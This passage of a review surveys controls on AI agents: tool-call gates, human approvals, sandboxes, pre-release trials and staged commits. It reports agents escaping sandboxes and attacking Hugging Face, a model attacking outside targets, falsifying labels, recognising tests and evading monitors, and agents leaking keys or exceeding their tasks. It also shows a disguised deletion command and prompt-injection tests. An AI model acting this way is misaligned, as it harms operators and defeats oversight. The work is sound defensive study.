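SafeMCP achieves its better balance by trying to judge a call by its consequences without running it. SafeMCP is a fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter model that first predicts the state a requested call would produce, then classifies that state as safe, unsafe or critical. "Critical" means that nothing has gone wrong yet but some available action could cause a disaster. If the predicted state is unsafe, SafeMCP blocks the call. If it is critical, the call runs, but SafeMCP withholds the dangerous tools from the agent's next step. In one example, an agent has gained administrator access and could keep its connection open by turning off the firewall. SafeMCP withholds that tool, so the agent opens only the port it needs.

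Wang and colleagues also tested SafeMCP on ToolEmu, the tool emulator mentioned earlier. With GPT-4o as the agent, the share of the 144 cases without an undetected risky outcome rose from 42% to 99%, while the share with a useful result fell from 25% to 22%. On a benchmark whose environments were absent from its training, the average safety score rose from 31% to 78%. This is a large gain, but SafeMCP still left many more failures there than in familiar settings. The ToolEmu result is also limited because SafeMCP had to predict the replies of a simulator like those it had trained on, and a real company's systems contain facts that no simulator would produce.

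The predictions can also be wrong. In one case that Wang and colleagues describe, a search for a guest returned an ambiguous result, and SafeMCP did not predict the danger. It blocked the next call, which would have emailed someone's access history to the wrong person.

A prediction is still calculated from the same history and request that any other gate could use. It may use that evidence better, but it can't add missing evidence, such as an API key in a log the agent hasn't opened yet. To get new evidence, the gate has to check the system itself. *Sovereign Agentic Loops* (He and Yu, 2026) gives the example of a correctly written command to shut down a cloud server that runs a critical database. The database's presence on that server is in the company's records but not in the command. The paper's gate compares each request with the real state of the system and with company policy before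 anything runs. In a prototype for cloud infrastructure, the policy check stopped 93% of unsafe requests, and a comparison of each request with the agent's stated reasons stopped the rest, with a median delay of 12.4 milliseconds. This approach works for facts that somebody has recorded and written a policy about.

### Asking a person

A person can have information that no rule or guard model has, such as that a colleague still needs an old branch. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that the agent's original default was to ask the user to accept or reject every file write and shell command before it ran.

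Just before a tool call runs is the right time to check it, but the command alone may not give a reviewer enough information. For example, `git reset --hard` discards any changes that a developer has not yet committed to the project's history, but the command does not show whether there are any. A reviewer, whether a person or a model, also needs to know the state of the project. Claude Code's guard model now receives this information before it judges such a command, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

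People also approve most prompts out of habit. In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of them, and by August the figure was 97%. A high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness, since most commands are harmless. Users did reject 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them, but people may reject a plan simply because they prefer another approach.

A controlled test gives better evidence. Anthropic paid 1,053 testers to do coding work and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. The testers rejected it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rejection rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after fifty or more prompts. Testers caught six of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode allowed, so a second check by the same people would have added little. Anthropic sells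 the feature it was testing, and the testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects. People protecting their own data would probably do better, but they would have to do much better to match auto mode.

More time does not guarantee a good review. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed Python tasks with a coding agent. The instructions warned that the supplied checks covered only basic functions, and in two of each person's six tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that those checks did not detect. Participants missed the defect in 43 of 71 such tasks, and in 34 of those 43, they rated their confidence that the code met all its requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) likewise found professional developers treating test results as guarantees that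 code was correct.

These participants were accepting finished code rather than approving single commands, so the miss rate does not apply to permission prompts, but two other findings are more useful here. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, and nobody can spend minutes on each of a hundred prompts. Alertness also faded quickly. Right after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects, but when one trouble-free task came in between, they caught 1 of 11. The second group is small, though Dissanayake and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for task difficulty.

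Human approval is easiest to defend when it is rarely required. In Progent's tests, only 6% of the revisions to the rules gave the agent new permissions, and no attack succeeded when a person reviewed the initial rules and each of the revisions that added permissions. Frequent prompts also drive people to turn off permission checks. Anthropic found that a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions began with these checks disabled. It still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and reviewers are more likely to read each prompt if they see only a couple a day.

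### When a routine call runs something else

Most of the gates above evaluate a call by its text, which can be a poor guide to what the call will do. A rule that looks for `rm`, the usual deletion command, can miss `r=rm; $r -rf /`, which stores the command's name in a variable and then tries to delete everything on the machine. It would also miss a Python program that deletes files with the language's own functions.

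*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) reduces the first problem by rewriting commands before checking them. The software replaces variables with their values, decodes escaped characters and expands abbreviations. It then applies its rules to every version and uses the most severe verdict. It gave the right verdict on about 93% of disguised commands in a set of 630 scenarios. However, Yang had already used those scenarios to patch the rules, so the software would probably be less accurate on new disguises.

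Claude Code's guard model follows a similar principle for programs. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, Anthropic instructs the guard to judge the script's contents, which appear in the agent's earlier call. Auto mode also suspends any standing permission to run all Python programs, because it would let the most dangerous commands skip the guard. But if the agent runs a script that somebody else left in the project, the script's contents appear in neither the user's messages nor the agent's calls. The guard then has to judge the script by little more than its file name, and it doesn't check the script's individual actions once it is running.

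### Harm spread over several allowed calls

A gate that checks each tool call separately would probably have allowed the Slack leak, because each step looked routine. In the case of the agent that renamed its own account "Alex Turner", Wang and colleagues point out that the damage came from how the steps connected, and that no single step was a familiar kind of model error.

A gate can keep a record of earlier calls and apply stateful rules, which take those calls into account along with the current one. The simplest kind keeps a running total, which lets the gate enforce the purchasing agent's budget for the whole task. AgentTrust checks for dangerous sequences. One of its seven patterns is reading a file that usually holds passwords, encoding the contents and sending them to a website. None of these steps is alarming by itself, but the gate raises the risk level when they occur in that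 order.

Checking a call against earlier ones helps most when people know the dangerous sequence in advance. The Slack leak probably wouldn't have matched a known sequence, because the key came from an ordinary log file. A broader rule that blocked every outgoing message after the agent had read any log would have stopped the leak, but it would also have blocked the harmless notification that was the point of the task. To tell the two apart, the gate would need a record of where the message's contents came from, which a list of past calls does not provide.

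### Approvals that go stale

Conditions can change between when an action is approved and when it runs. Security researchers call this weakness "time of check to time of use". *Mind the Gap* (2025) examined it in agents generally, and *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) in agents that use a web browser. A browser agent captures the page, but the page can change while the model chooses an action, so a click meant for one button may land on another. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, found only these two lines of work on the problem, even though the browser study showed it was common and exploitable across ten open-source agents.

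Human approval widens the gap between checking a call and running it from seconds to minutes or hours. Suppose that at noon a person checks that the folder `old-backup` holds only duplicates and approves an agent's call to delete it. At five past, a colleague moves the only copy of this month's accounts into the folder. At ten past, the agent runs exactly the call that the person approved and deletes the accounts with the folder.

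A countermeasure in *Mind the Gap* uses a model to rewrite the user's request so that it tells the agent to confirm the current state immediately before acting. This relies on the agent to follow the instruction. *Atomicity for Agents* instead uses software to check the page for relevant changes just before the action runs.

For files and records, the harness can also bind the approval to an exact object and version. The person then approves the deletion of one particular folder with particular contents, which the harness records as a short fingerprint calculated from the files. The gate recalculates the fingerprint just before the deletion. The colleague's file has changed it, so the approval no longer applies and the gate must request a new one. The folder could still change in the short time between this check and the deletion. Only the storage service can close that gap, by accepting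 a request such as "delete this if it is still version 3" and carrying out the check and the deletion as a single step.

The approval also has to cover everything it depended on. Deleting a duplicate is safe only while the original exists. If someone deletes the original after the approval, the duplicate's fingerprint stays the same, so the approval still looks valid even though the agent is about to delete the last copy. The harness would have to record the original's existence as a condition of the approval and stop anyone from removing the original until the duplicate is deleted.

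## The case for confining what the agent can reach

A sandbox limits which files, networks and credentials the agent's programs can use, so unlike a tool-call gate, it can prevent harm without first identifying a request as harmful. If those programs cannot write to the folder that holds the backups, no command can delete the backups, even one that runs a script nobody has inspected.

In terms of the earlier formal argument, a sandbox is no better than a gate at telling harmful runs from harmless ones. It blocks every run that attempts a forbidden action, whether the run is harmful or harmless. This doesn't hinder the agent's work when the task never needs the forbidden action. For example, an agent that tidies a website's files has no reason to open the company's accounts.

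Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (May 2026) describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code instructions that would leak credentials. Claude leaked them in 24 of 25 attempts. Anthropic's guards judge an action partly by what the user asked for, so they had little chance of recognising the harm in an action the user had requested. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the environment would have worked, either by keeping the credentials out of reach or by blocking the outgoing connection.

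Confinement also lets the agent work with fewer interruptions. The OpenAI engineer Wiesen writes in *Building a safe, effective sandbox to enable Codex on Windows* that Windows users of Codex once had to choose between approving nearly every command and letting the agent run everything unchecked. Anthropic added a sandbox to Claude Code in October 2025 and saw 84% fewer permission prompts in its own use, according to *Beyond permission prompts*. Betts, Gaitonde and Haugland of Cursor, a code editor with built-in agents, reported in February 2026 in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that sandboxed agents stopped 40% less often than others. The sandboxed agents most often stopped to ask for approval to reach the internet.

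The two companies counted different things, so the figures don't show which sandbox is better, and neither figure measures harm. An 84% cut would reduce 100 prompts to 16. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, so someone who sees only 16 should be somewhat more alert. But nobody reviews the commands behind the other 84, so their safety depends on the sandbox's limits being set correctly.

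### Four layers around one task

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy a project folder called `website`. The agent should delete files the site no longer uses, run the tests and send the result to the team's code server for review. The developer's laptop also holds a key that controls the company's cloud servers, and a folder called `accounts` with the only copy of this month's books.

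File limits protect what lies outside the working folder, `website`. By default, Codex can read files almost anywhere, but it can write only in the working folder and has no internet access. If the agent gets a path wrong and tries to delete `accounts`, the operating system blocks the deletion. Wiesen explains that the limits also apply to every program that a command starts, so they cover a script whose contents a guard model never received, which was a weak point of checking tool calls. Within the working folder, Codex keeps the `.git` subfolder, which stores the project's earlier versions, read-only. The agent can therefore delete a page of the site but not the saved copy that the developer would use to restore it.

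These file limits still let the agent read the cloud key, and if the key leaks, the disclosure can't be undone. Network limits address this risk. Claude Code's sandbox sends all internet traffic through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that passes on requests to approved domains and asks the user about new ones. OpenAI (2026) describes a similar policy for its own staff's use of Codex, which also always blocks certain domains. In the example, the developer could approve only the site from which the tests download software packages. The agent would then be unable to send the key elsewhere or use it to delete the cloud servers. Anthropic argues that both file and network limits are necessary, because an agent without network limits can send out any secret it can read, and one without file limits can tamper with the sandbox and regain network access.

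*Sandlock* (2026) suggests splitting a task into stages with different limits, so that no stage has access to both untrusted material and the network. Here, the agent could download the packages first and then tidy the folder offline. For agents that work in a web browser, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* describes ceLLMate, a system that limits the requests the browser sends to websites. Any change to a website's data has to arrive as a request, so there is no need to guess what a click will do.

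Containers and small virtual machines go further by giving the agent's programs a separate file system, which holds only what somebody puts there. A container normally shares the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer, while a virtual machine runs its own. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, runs its code in a virtual machine that can reach only the folder the user selected and the agent's settings folder on the computer. In the example, the agent's programs could not read or change `accounts` or the cloud key. Anthropic chose this stronger isolation because Cowork's users often can't judge whether a shell command is safe.

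Developers of coding agents have often preferred lighter sandboxes. Betts and colleagues rejected virtual machines on Apple computers because they start slowly and use too much memory, and containers because they run only Linux programs. Wiesen rejected a disposable Windows virtual machine because Codex has to work with the developer's actual project and tools.

Limits on credentials, rather than any of these three layers, protect the team's code server, which the agent must reach to deliver its work. In the web version of Claude Code, the real credential for the code server stays outside the sandbox. Programs inside hold a substitute that only a special proxy accepts. The proxy attaches the real credential only after checking that the agent is sending its changes to the branch chosen for the task. The agent can therefore submit the tidied folder but can't overwrite the team's main version.

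Credentials can also be made to expire quickly, as six national cyber agencies recommend for agents, according to the news site CyberScoop. This limits how long a thief can use a stolen credential. But deleting a database can take seconds, so limiting the credential to one resource does more to prevent irreversible effects.

### Coverage and detail

A control can act only on what passes through it. Toyoda, Leung and U (2026), in *guardscope*, worked out how much that is for controls in different positions. They listed 15 paths by which an agent's decision can become an effect, and eight designs, ranging from no control at all to one in the kernel. One common position is a gateway, which sits between the harness and its tools and checks the requests that pass through. Four of the designs show the range:

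| Position of the control | Paths it can always check, out of 15 | What it can read |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway for remote tools | 1 | The full request |
| Gateway for remote and local tools | 3 | The full request |
| The harness's own permission check | 5 | Tool name, arguments and session |
| Kernel | 13 | File paths, network addresses and process history |

The kernel covers nearly everything, because programs have to go through it to use files or the network, but it provides the least detail. A kernel control could detect that a program had opened a file in `accounts`, but not which tool call led to this or what the program would do with the contents. It also picks up activity from programs that have nothing to do with the agent. A gateway could read the full text of an outgoing message, but only if the message went through it.

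To test the analysis, Toyoda and colleagues replayed a fixed set of 15 actions under each design, without a model, and compared the control's log with a separate record from the kernel. The actions used only four of the 15 paths, so most of the table rests on reasoning about the designs. The results for the gateways and the harness matched the predictions. ActPlane, the kernel control they tested, checked only seven of the 15 actions, because a kernel control checks only the kernel operations its developers have connected it to. Thirteen paths is therefore the most a kernel control could check, and a given product may check far fewer. "Checked" means only that the control had a chance to decide, and the study did not measure whether controls decide correctly.

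Combining a gateway with the harness's permission check gives more detail, but five of the 15 paths pass through neither. Toyoda and colleagues recommend pairing controls at different layers, such as the harness and the kernel, because the harness covers the one path that the kernel can never check.

The study also gives some direct support for confinement. One design blocked all network access that bypassed the gateway. Under that design, both actions that tried to connect directly failed, and the kernel's record confirmed it. The gateway could not have stopped them, because neither action reached it.

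### Harm inside the walls

All four layers leave `website` exposed. The agent is allowed to delete files there because that is its task, so it could delete every photograph not saved to the project's history. Anthropic acknowledges that a compromised Claude could damage anything in the folder it has been given.

Finer limits help with some tasks. Cowork can open a folder in a mode that allows reading and writing but not deleting. This suits an agent that adds reports to an archive, though a ban on deletion might not stop it from overwriting a report with nonsense. The mode doesn't suit an agent whose job is to delete files. The harness could let that agent work on a private copy and put the result in place after a check, but this prevents a mistake only if the check detects it.

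Network limits have the same weakness, because approving a domain lets the agent use everything the service offers. Anthropic learned this when an outside researcher showed that data could leave Cowork through a service the product needed. It now treats approving a domain as granting the agent abilities, and it restricted this one to requests that carry the session's own credential. But a purchasing agent needs access to the payment service, and with that access it could still pay the wrong supplier.

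Some of the harm a confined agent can do happens only because its access is too broad. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which five other national cyber agencies helped to write, describes an agent that installs software updates and has broad write access to the company's computers. Someone outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and clean up the firewall logs, and it deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Installing a patch doesn't require permission to delete firewall logs, so tighter limits would have prevented the loss without affecting the patching. The agencies recommend that agents have no write access to logs.

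The objection to confinement is strongest when the task requires the same ability that could cause the harm. Fixed rules for tool calls share this limit. An agent that chooses which photographs to delete or which supplier to pay needs either a control that examines each action or a backup that would survive a mistake.

### The cost of tight limits

The six agencies advise organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk tasks. But restricting an agent's access also limits the work it can do. Anthropic says that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services. Such access is now routine there, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

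Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured how strict limits affect coding agents' success rates and costs. They gave 12 agents 89 command-line tasks, first without restrictions and then with three kinds of limit. The restricted agents could connect only to a fixed list of domains, could write only in a small set of folders and had no administrator rights. Every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by between 16% and 167%. The agent whose success rate fell least had the largest rise in cost.

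The losses were concentrated in certain tasks. Davidovich and colleagues ran the benchmark's own solution to each task under the limits and, if it failed, tried to write another.

| Effect of the limits on the task | Tasks | Success without limits | Success with limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark's solution still works | 50 | 73.8% | 71.8% |
| Only a different solution works | 32 | 70.3% | 54.5% |

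The small drop in the first row could be noise. The remaining seven tasks became impossible because each required something the limits blocked. Before giving an agent any work, an operator can use the same method to test proposed limits, by running the scripts that staff already use for a job with those limits in place. If a script fails, the operator can permit the one folder or domain it needs, or not assign that job to the agent.

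Some of the lost performance may also be avoidable. The agents in this study received ordinary error messages that didn't explain the limits. They rarely gave up early, and most of the extra failures were runs that ran out of time or produced a wrong answer. At Cursor, Betts and colleagues noticed agents repeating the same blocked command. The agents recovered far better once the harness showed them which limit had caused the failure and, in some cases, a suggestion to ask for permission. Davidovich and colleagues measured only how much the limits reduced performance, so their results can't show whether the added security was worth it.

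### When isolation fails

The case for confinement depends on the agent being unable to escape. A report by the outside evaluator METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), found that in July 2026 about 700 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during an evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic has also seen Claude models escape a sandbox to finish a task. It says that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down.

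Anthropic's experience suggests that operators should prefer established isolation software and keep custom components few and simple. In its products, the widely used isolation software held up, while the parts its own engineers built around it failed. Operators need to know how a product works to judge it by this standard, but the software developer Willison (2026) complains that makers of sandboxes rarely document them thoroughly enough for users to know how far to trust them.

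Strong isolation can also make a failure harder to notice. The virtual machine that confined Cowork kept companies' security software from inspecting what happened inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not the same as live monitoring.

Several layers are safer than one if no single fault can defeat them all. In the tidying example, the file limits, the network limits and the virtual machine all run on the developer's laptop, so an agent that gained full control of the laptop could defeat all three. It could then delete `accounts` and use the cloud key. It still could not delete a copy of the accounts on a separate server if the laptop held no credential for deleting it.

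## The case for testing the agent before it gets real access

A trial lets an agent make mistakes where they do no damage. The agent that renamed itself "Alex Turner" did so in a simulation, so its misdirected message reached no real colleague. The operator of such a trial gets the complete history of a run, including its effects, before the agent touches a real system. Testing therefore seems to avoid the trade-off between acting early and having enough evidence.

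Asking a model what it would do is a poor substitute for testing it with tools. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, 2026) tested two models under the same rules for financial transactions in 1,500 generated scenarios. Neither model broke a rule when it could only reply in text, but violation rates reached 85% when the models had tools to make the transactions in a simulated environment.

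Trials also show which precautions work. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GPT-6 Astra, the model OpenAI released in September 2026, in simulated cybersecurity exercises where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model, Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs, for example by trying to get malicious code accepted into an open-source project. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out internet access, it attacked outside targets in 2 of 500 runs. Running the same comparison with real access would have exposed real projects to these attacks.

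A trial shows how an agent tends to behave, which helps an operator decide how much access to give it. A deletion the agent attempts next month would still need its own check before it runs, because the trial can't show whether that deletion will be right.

### Trials for a database agent

Suppose a company wants an agent to manage its customer database, and a typical request is "remove the inactive customers".

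The easiest trial to set up uses emulated tools, an approach that began with ToolEmu, which Ruan and colleagues introduced in 2023. A language model receives a description of each tool. When the agent makes a call, this model writes a plausible reply, such as "312 rows deleted", and another model later scores the whole run for safety. Nobody has to build a database, and the emulator can generate awkward situations to test the agent. The company would learn whether the agent asks what "inactive" means before it deletes anything, but not what the deletion does to its invoices, because the emulator has only the tool's description.

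Failures found in emulation also need to be checked. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) cites a finding that human reviewers judged 31.2% of the failures ToolEmu reported not to be real. *EnvSimBench* (2026) tests the emulator instead of the agent. It gives a language model the state of an environment and an action, and checks whether the model predicts the correct new state and reply. Emulator errors matter more in long runs. If the emulator returns rows from a table that was deleted earlier, everything the agent does afterwards is based on data that should no longer exist.

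A resettable test service avoids this by running real database software with made-up customers. The harness restores the same starting state after every run, so the company can repeat the trial hundreds of times, and ordinary code can compare the tables before and after. If the test database has the same structure as the real one, the trial could show that deleting a customer also deletes that customer's invoices. But the trial would miss that a faulty import years ago marked forty paying customers as inactive, unless somebody thought to put such an error in the test data.

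A copy of the production database, restored from last night's backup onto a separate server, would include those forty customers, but not the colleagues who edit records while the agent works or the billing service that reads them. The copy would also hold real people's data, and its settings may include working passwords for live systems, which the agent could use to do real damage during a test. The trial therefore needs strong isolation, which was missing from the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack.

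In a red-team test, people or other models try to make the agent fail. For example, they might hide an instruction in a customer's notes that tells the agent to export the customer table. A good result covers only the attacks they tried. The security company Gray Swan tested GPT-6 Astra against 1,810 selected prompt injections and estimated that an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario would succeed 8.5% of the time, compared with 27.0% for OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The new rate is much lower, but still high for an agent that can delete customer records.

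### What recent tests have found

Several benchmarks from late 2026 test whether agents cause damage during ordinary work. *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) has 150 tasks that tend to lead coding agents into unintended harm. About half (51.3%) involve deleting, wiping or truncating data, such as a script that erases earlier log entries when run in one of its modes. In another example, an agent lets anyone on the machine change files because the request said that teammates should have no trouble with access.

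*Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests approval systems on SABER, a set of 682 command-line tasks. In 275 tasks, someone has planted instructions in the agent's files or tool results. Another 174 are reasonable requests that the agent could carry out badly. In the remaining 233, the user explicitly asks for something that the state of the project shows to be dangerous. The researchers corrected SABER's automatic scoring because it marked some harmless runs as harmful.

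Checking only whether an agent finished its task misses much of this damage. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents often overstepped while appearing to succeed. On file-management tasks, the agent with the highest rate changed unrelated files in 21.5% of cases. On system tasks, the agent with the highest rate made unwanted changes to the working environment in 53% of cases. Such changes included installing software and running `git checkout`, a command that can discard a developer's unsaved work.

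OpenAI's own tests covered office work, including email, web browsing and sales software. The tasks had deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, but each had a safe solution. OpenAI ran the tests with and without a confirmation policy, which specifies when the model should stop and ask the user.

| Unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Sol with policy | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Astra with policy |
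|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 18.8% | 8.0% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
| Unauthorised transaction | 38.0% | 7.4% | 6.8% | 4.3% |
| Data leak | 14.1% | 8.8% | 4.3% | 4.5% |
| Destructive action | 2.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Service disruption | 0.8% | 1.0% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

A zero in Astra's results is weak evidence that a failure won't happen, even for an operator worried only about deletions. In the last row, Astra disrupted no services without the policy and a few with it. An instruction to ask first is unlikely to have caused this. More likely, rare failures turn up in some samples and not in others.

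### How much a clean record proves

Suppose each run fails independently with probability $p$. The chance that $n$ runs all succeed is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

After 300 clean runs, the failure rate could still be as high as 1%. At that rate, an agent handling 100 real deletion requests would have a 63% chance of getting at least one wrong. Lowering that upper bound to one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean runs.

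A small test can miss rare failures. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task 10,000 times, and the model falsified data labels in 17 runs. At that rate, a trial of 300 runs would have had a 60% chance of showing no falsification.

The bound also holds only if the trials resemble the agent's future work. Three hundred trials of "remove the inactive customers" give very little evidence about how the agent will handle "merge the duplicate accounts". The bound doesn't hold against attackers, who pick the requests most likely to fail, and it covers only failures that the scoring detects.

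Deliberately difficult tests like OpenAI's are a partial remedy because they make failures more common, so it takes fewer runs to find them. However, their failure rates don't estimate how often the agent will fail in everyday use.

### Where the test differs from the job

Robotics researchers have long dealt with machines that work in simulation but fail in the real world. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (2026) applies their approach to AI agents and divides the gap into four parts: what the agent observes, what it can do, how its actions change the environment, and what counts as success. The database agent could face all four. The real database might return a confusing error that the test version never produced. The agent's real account might have administrator permissions that somebody granted years ago and forgot. A deletion might set off a clean-up program that the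 test server doesn't have. And while the test rewards safe work, a manager may judge the agent on whether it finishes by five o'clock.

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), which generates test scenarios for agents automatically, has similar limits. Its simulations cannot fully reproduce ambiguous surroundings, unreliable tools or the pressure to finish a task despite a safety rule.

Simulated users are also a problem. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 451 real users with 31 language models playing the user, and found that the simulated users made the tasks easier and raised the agents' success rates. For example, if an agent asks what "inactive" means, a simulated manager might give a precise definition, while a real one might give a vague answer such as "the old ones."

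*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* found that benchmarks with more realistic environments report more unsafe behaviour. This suggests that simple simulations understate the risk, although the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

### When a model recognises the test

An agent may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Fortune's *‘I think you’re testing me’* (October 2025) reported that Apollo could not rule out that this partly explained Claude Sonnet 4.5's low rates of deception. The problem has grown since then. When Apollo tested GPT-6 Astra, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of runs at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way, because the model was so often aware of being evaluated and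 testing lasted only three days.

OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November, eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. The new card reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra had. It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the similar scores as a sign of lost ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them.

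A model that recognises it is being tested might behave better than usual because it expects a grade, or more carelessly because it believes nothing is real. UK AISI could not tell how far that belief explained Astra's attacks, since the model often considered in its reasoning that the environment might be simulated. AISI also noted that other companies' models had wrongly called parts of their environment simulated before causing real security incidents.

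If an agent behaves well only when it recognises a test, adding more runs doesn't help, because even 30,000 test runs without a failure put no upper limit on how often it will fail in real use.

### Trials on real work

Developers can build the test from work that people have already given an agent. OpenAI did this before releasing GPT-6 Astra, using 54,218 tasks from its own staff's use of Codex. For each task, it kept the conversation up to the last turn and had the new model redo that turn. A language model simulated the tool responses and could run code in a reconstruction of the original workspace. A monitor then graded each run from 0 to 4. Grade 3 covers behaviour that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking.

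Astra received 34 flags at grade 3 or above, and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73. In one of Astra's flagged runs, the user had asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a secret token in the service's settings and used it to read Slack messages. The designer of an invented service might never have thought to include such a token.

These runs were fairly realistic. When a model had to pick the genuine run from a pair, it chose the simulated one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of the runs, far below the rates in Apollo's tests, although the tasks were different. Neither model received a grade 4, which is for actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. By the 3/n rule, that puts the rate of such flags below about one in 18,000 for similar tasks. The rate of the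 behaviour itself could be higher, because OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade its monitors when told to.

The company with the database could run a similar test on a small scale by restoring the database as it stood before each of last year's clean-up requests, giving the agent the request, and comparing the agent's changes with the administrator's. But old requests reflect what people trusted earlier tools to do, and a more capable agent will probably get harder jobs and wider permissions.

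### Extending access in stages

The other reply is to keep testing after the agent starts real work. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* proposes moving from simulations to test versions of real applications, and then to limited, monitored work in which a person approves consequential actions. OpenAI followed a similar order internally with GPT-6 Astra, which had to pass alignment tests before staff could use it and then went through a period of restricted use before wider access. Monitoring covered all of the model's tool use and alerted people who could stop the model.

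For the database, the company could begin with read-only access. The agent would write each deletion command without running it, and an administrator would compare it with their own. The agent couldn't delete anything, though it could still leak what it reads. Next, it could delete up to 20 customers a day, and only those whose records are also in a backup it can't reach. Full access would come last. At 20 a day, the agent would need 15 working days to make 300 deletions, and even if all of them were correct, the upper bound on its error rate would be about 1%.

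A test result applies to one combination of model, instructions, tools and permissions. The company should repeat its tests whenever any of these changes, and turn each real mistake into a new test. New models arrive every few months, so an agent may not keep the same model long enough to build up much of a record.

Staged access works best for actions that the operator can try on a small scale first or back up beforehand. Some actions, such as announcing a merger or revealing a trade secret to a supplier, allow neither, so the first real use carries the full risk no matter how many trials came before it.

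## The case for holding effects back until the whole task is checked

Some actions, such as revealing a trade secret to a supplier, can't be tried on a small scale first. An operator can still let the agent do all the work leading up to such an action without taking it. The agent edits a private copy of the files, and its messages wait in a queue. A checker then examines the finished changes and messages, along with the record of how the agent produced them, before the harness puts anything into effect.

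Holding delays the commit, so the checker can examine the results of the agent's work while the effects can still be prevented. In the Slack leak, it would have the log that contained the API key, the summary drawn from that log, and the unsent message.

Holding effects back also suits the agent that tidies a website's files. A tool-call gate has to allow or block each deletion as the agent requests it. If the agent works on a private copy instead, the owner can check the finished site and the full list of deletions before any original files are deleted.

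### How Cordon holds a task

Chen and colleagues built a system called Cordon on this principle. It treats a task like a database transaction, so the task's changes take effect together or not at all. Cordon works in three phases, shown here with the Slack example.

1. *Prepare.* The agent reads the logs, and Cordon gives the result an identifier. When the agent runs a command to summarise the failures, Cordon copies the working folder to a temporary location, adds the agent's earlier changes from this task, and runs the command there, by default without network access. It then records which files the command created, changed or deleted. The agent's note on the fix also stays in the private version, where the agent can read it back. The Slack message goes into an outbox, a queue of unsent actions, with its destination, its lineage, the authority it needs and an idempotency key, a label that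 lets the receiving service recognise a repeat.
2. *Validate.* Cordon examines the file changes, the outbox and the lineage together. One of its nine rules forbids any path from a secret to a destination that has no authority to receive it. The path from log to summary to message breaks this rule.
3. *Commit or abort.* If the task passes, Cordon moves the files into the real folder and releases the messages. If it fails, Cordon discards the private changes and cancels the messages. It can also ask a person, whose approval then covers only that action and destination, for a limited time.

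Chen and colleagues write the condition for committing a task $T$ as

$$\mathrm{commit}(T) \Rightarrow \mathrm{valid}(T, C_t) \land \mathrm{staged}(E) \land \mathrm{recoverable}(W, D).$$

The task must satisfy the constraints in force at that moment ($C_t$). All its external effects ($E$) must still be pending, and Cordon must be able to restore every file the agent wrote or deleted ($W$ and $D$).

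A tool-call gate may have to allow or block a script without access to its contents. Running commands on a copy helps with this problem. In one test, a helper command that looked routine added data to the settings for SSH, a program for logging in to other computers. Cordon detected the changed file in the private copy and blocked the change.

Lineage is harder to record for text the model writes. A language model can draw on anything in its context, so once the agent has read the log, any later message might contain something from it. If the system linked every later message to the log as a precaution, it would also block the harmless notification, but if it linked each message only to the results the agent visibly used, it could miss a paraphrased secret.

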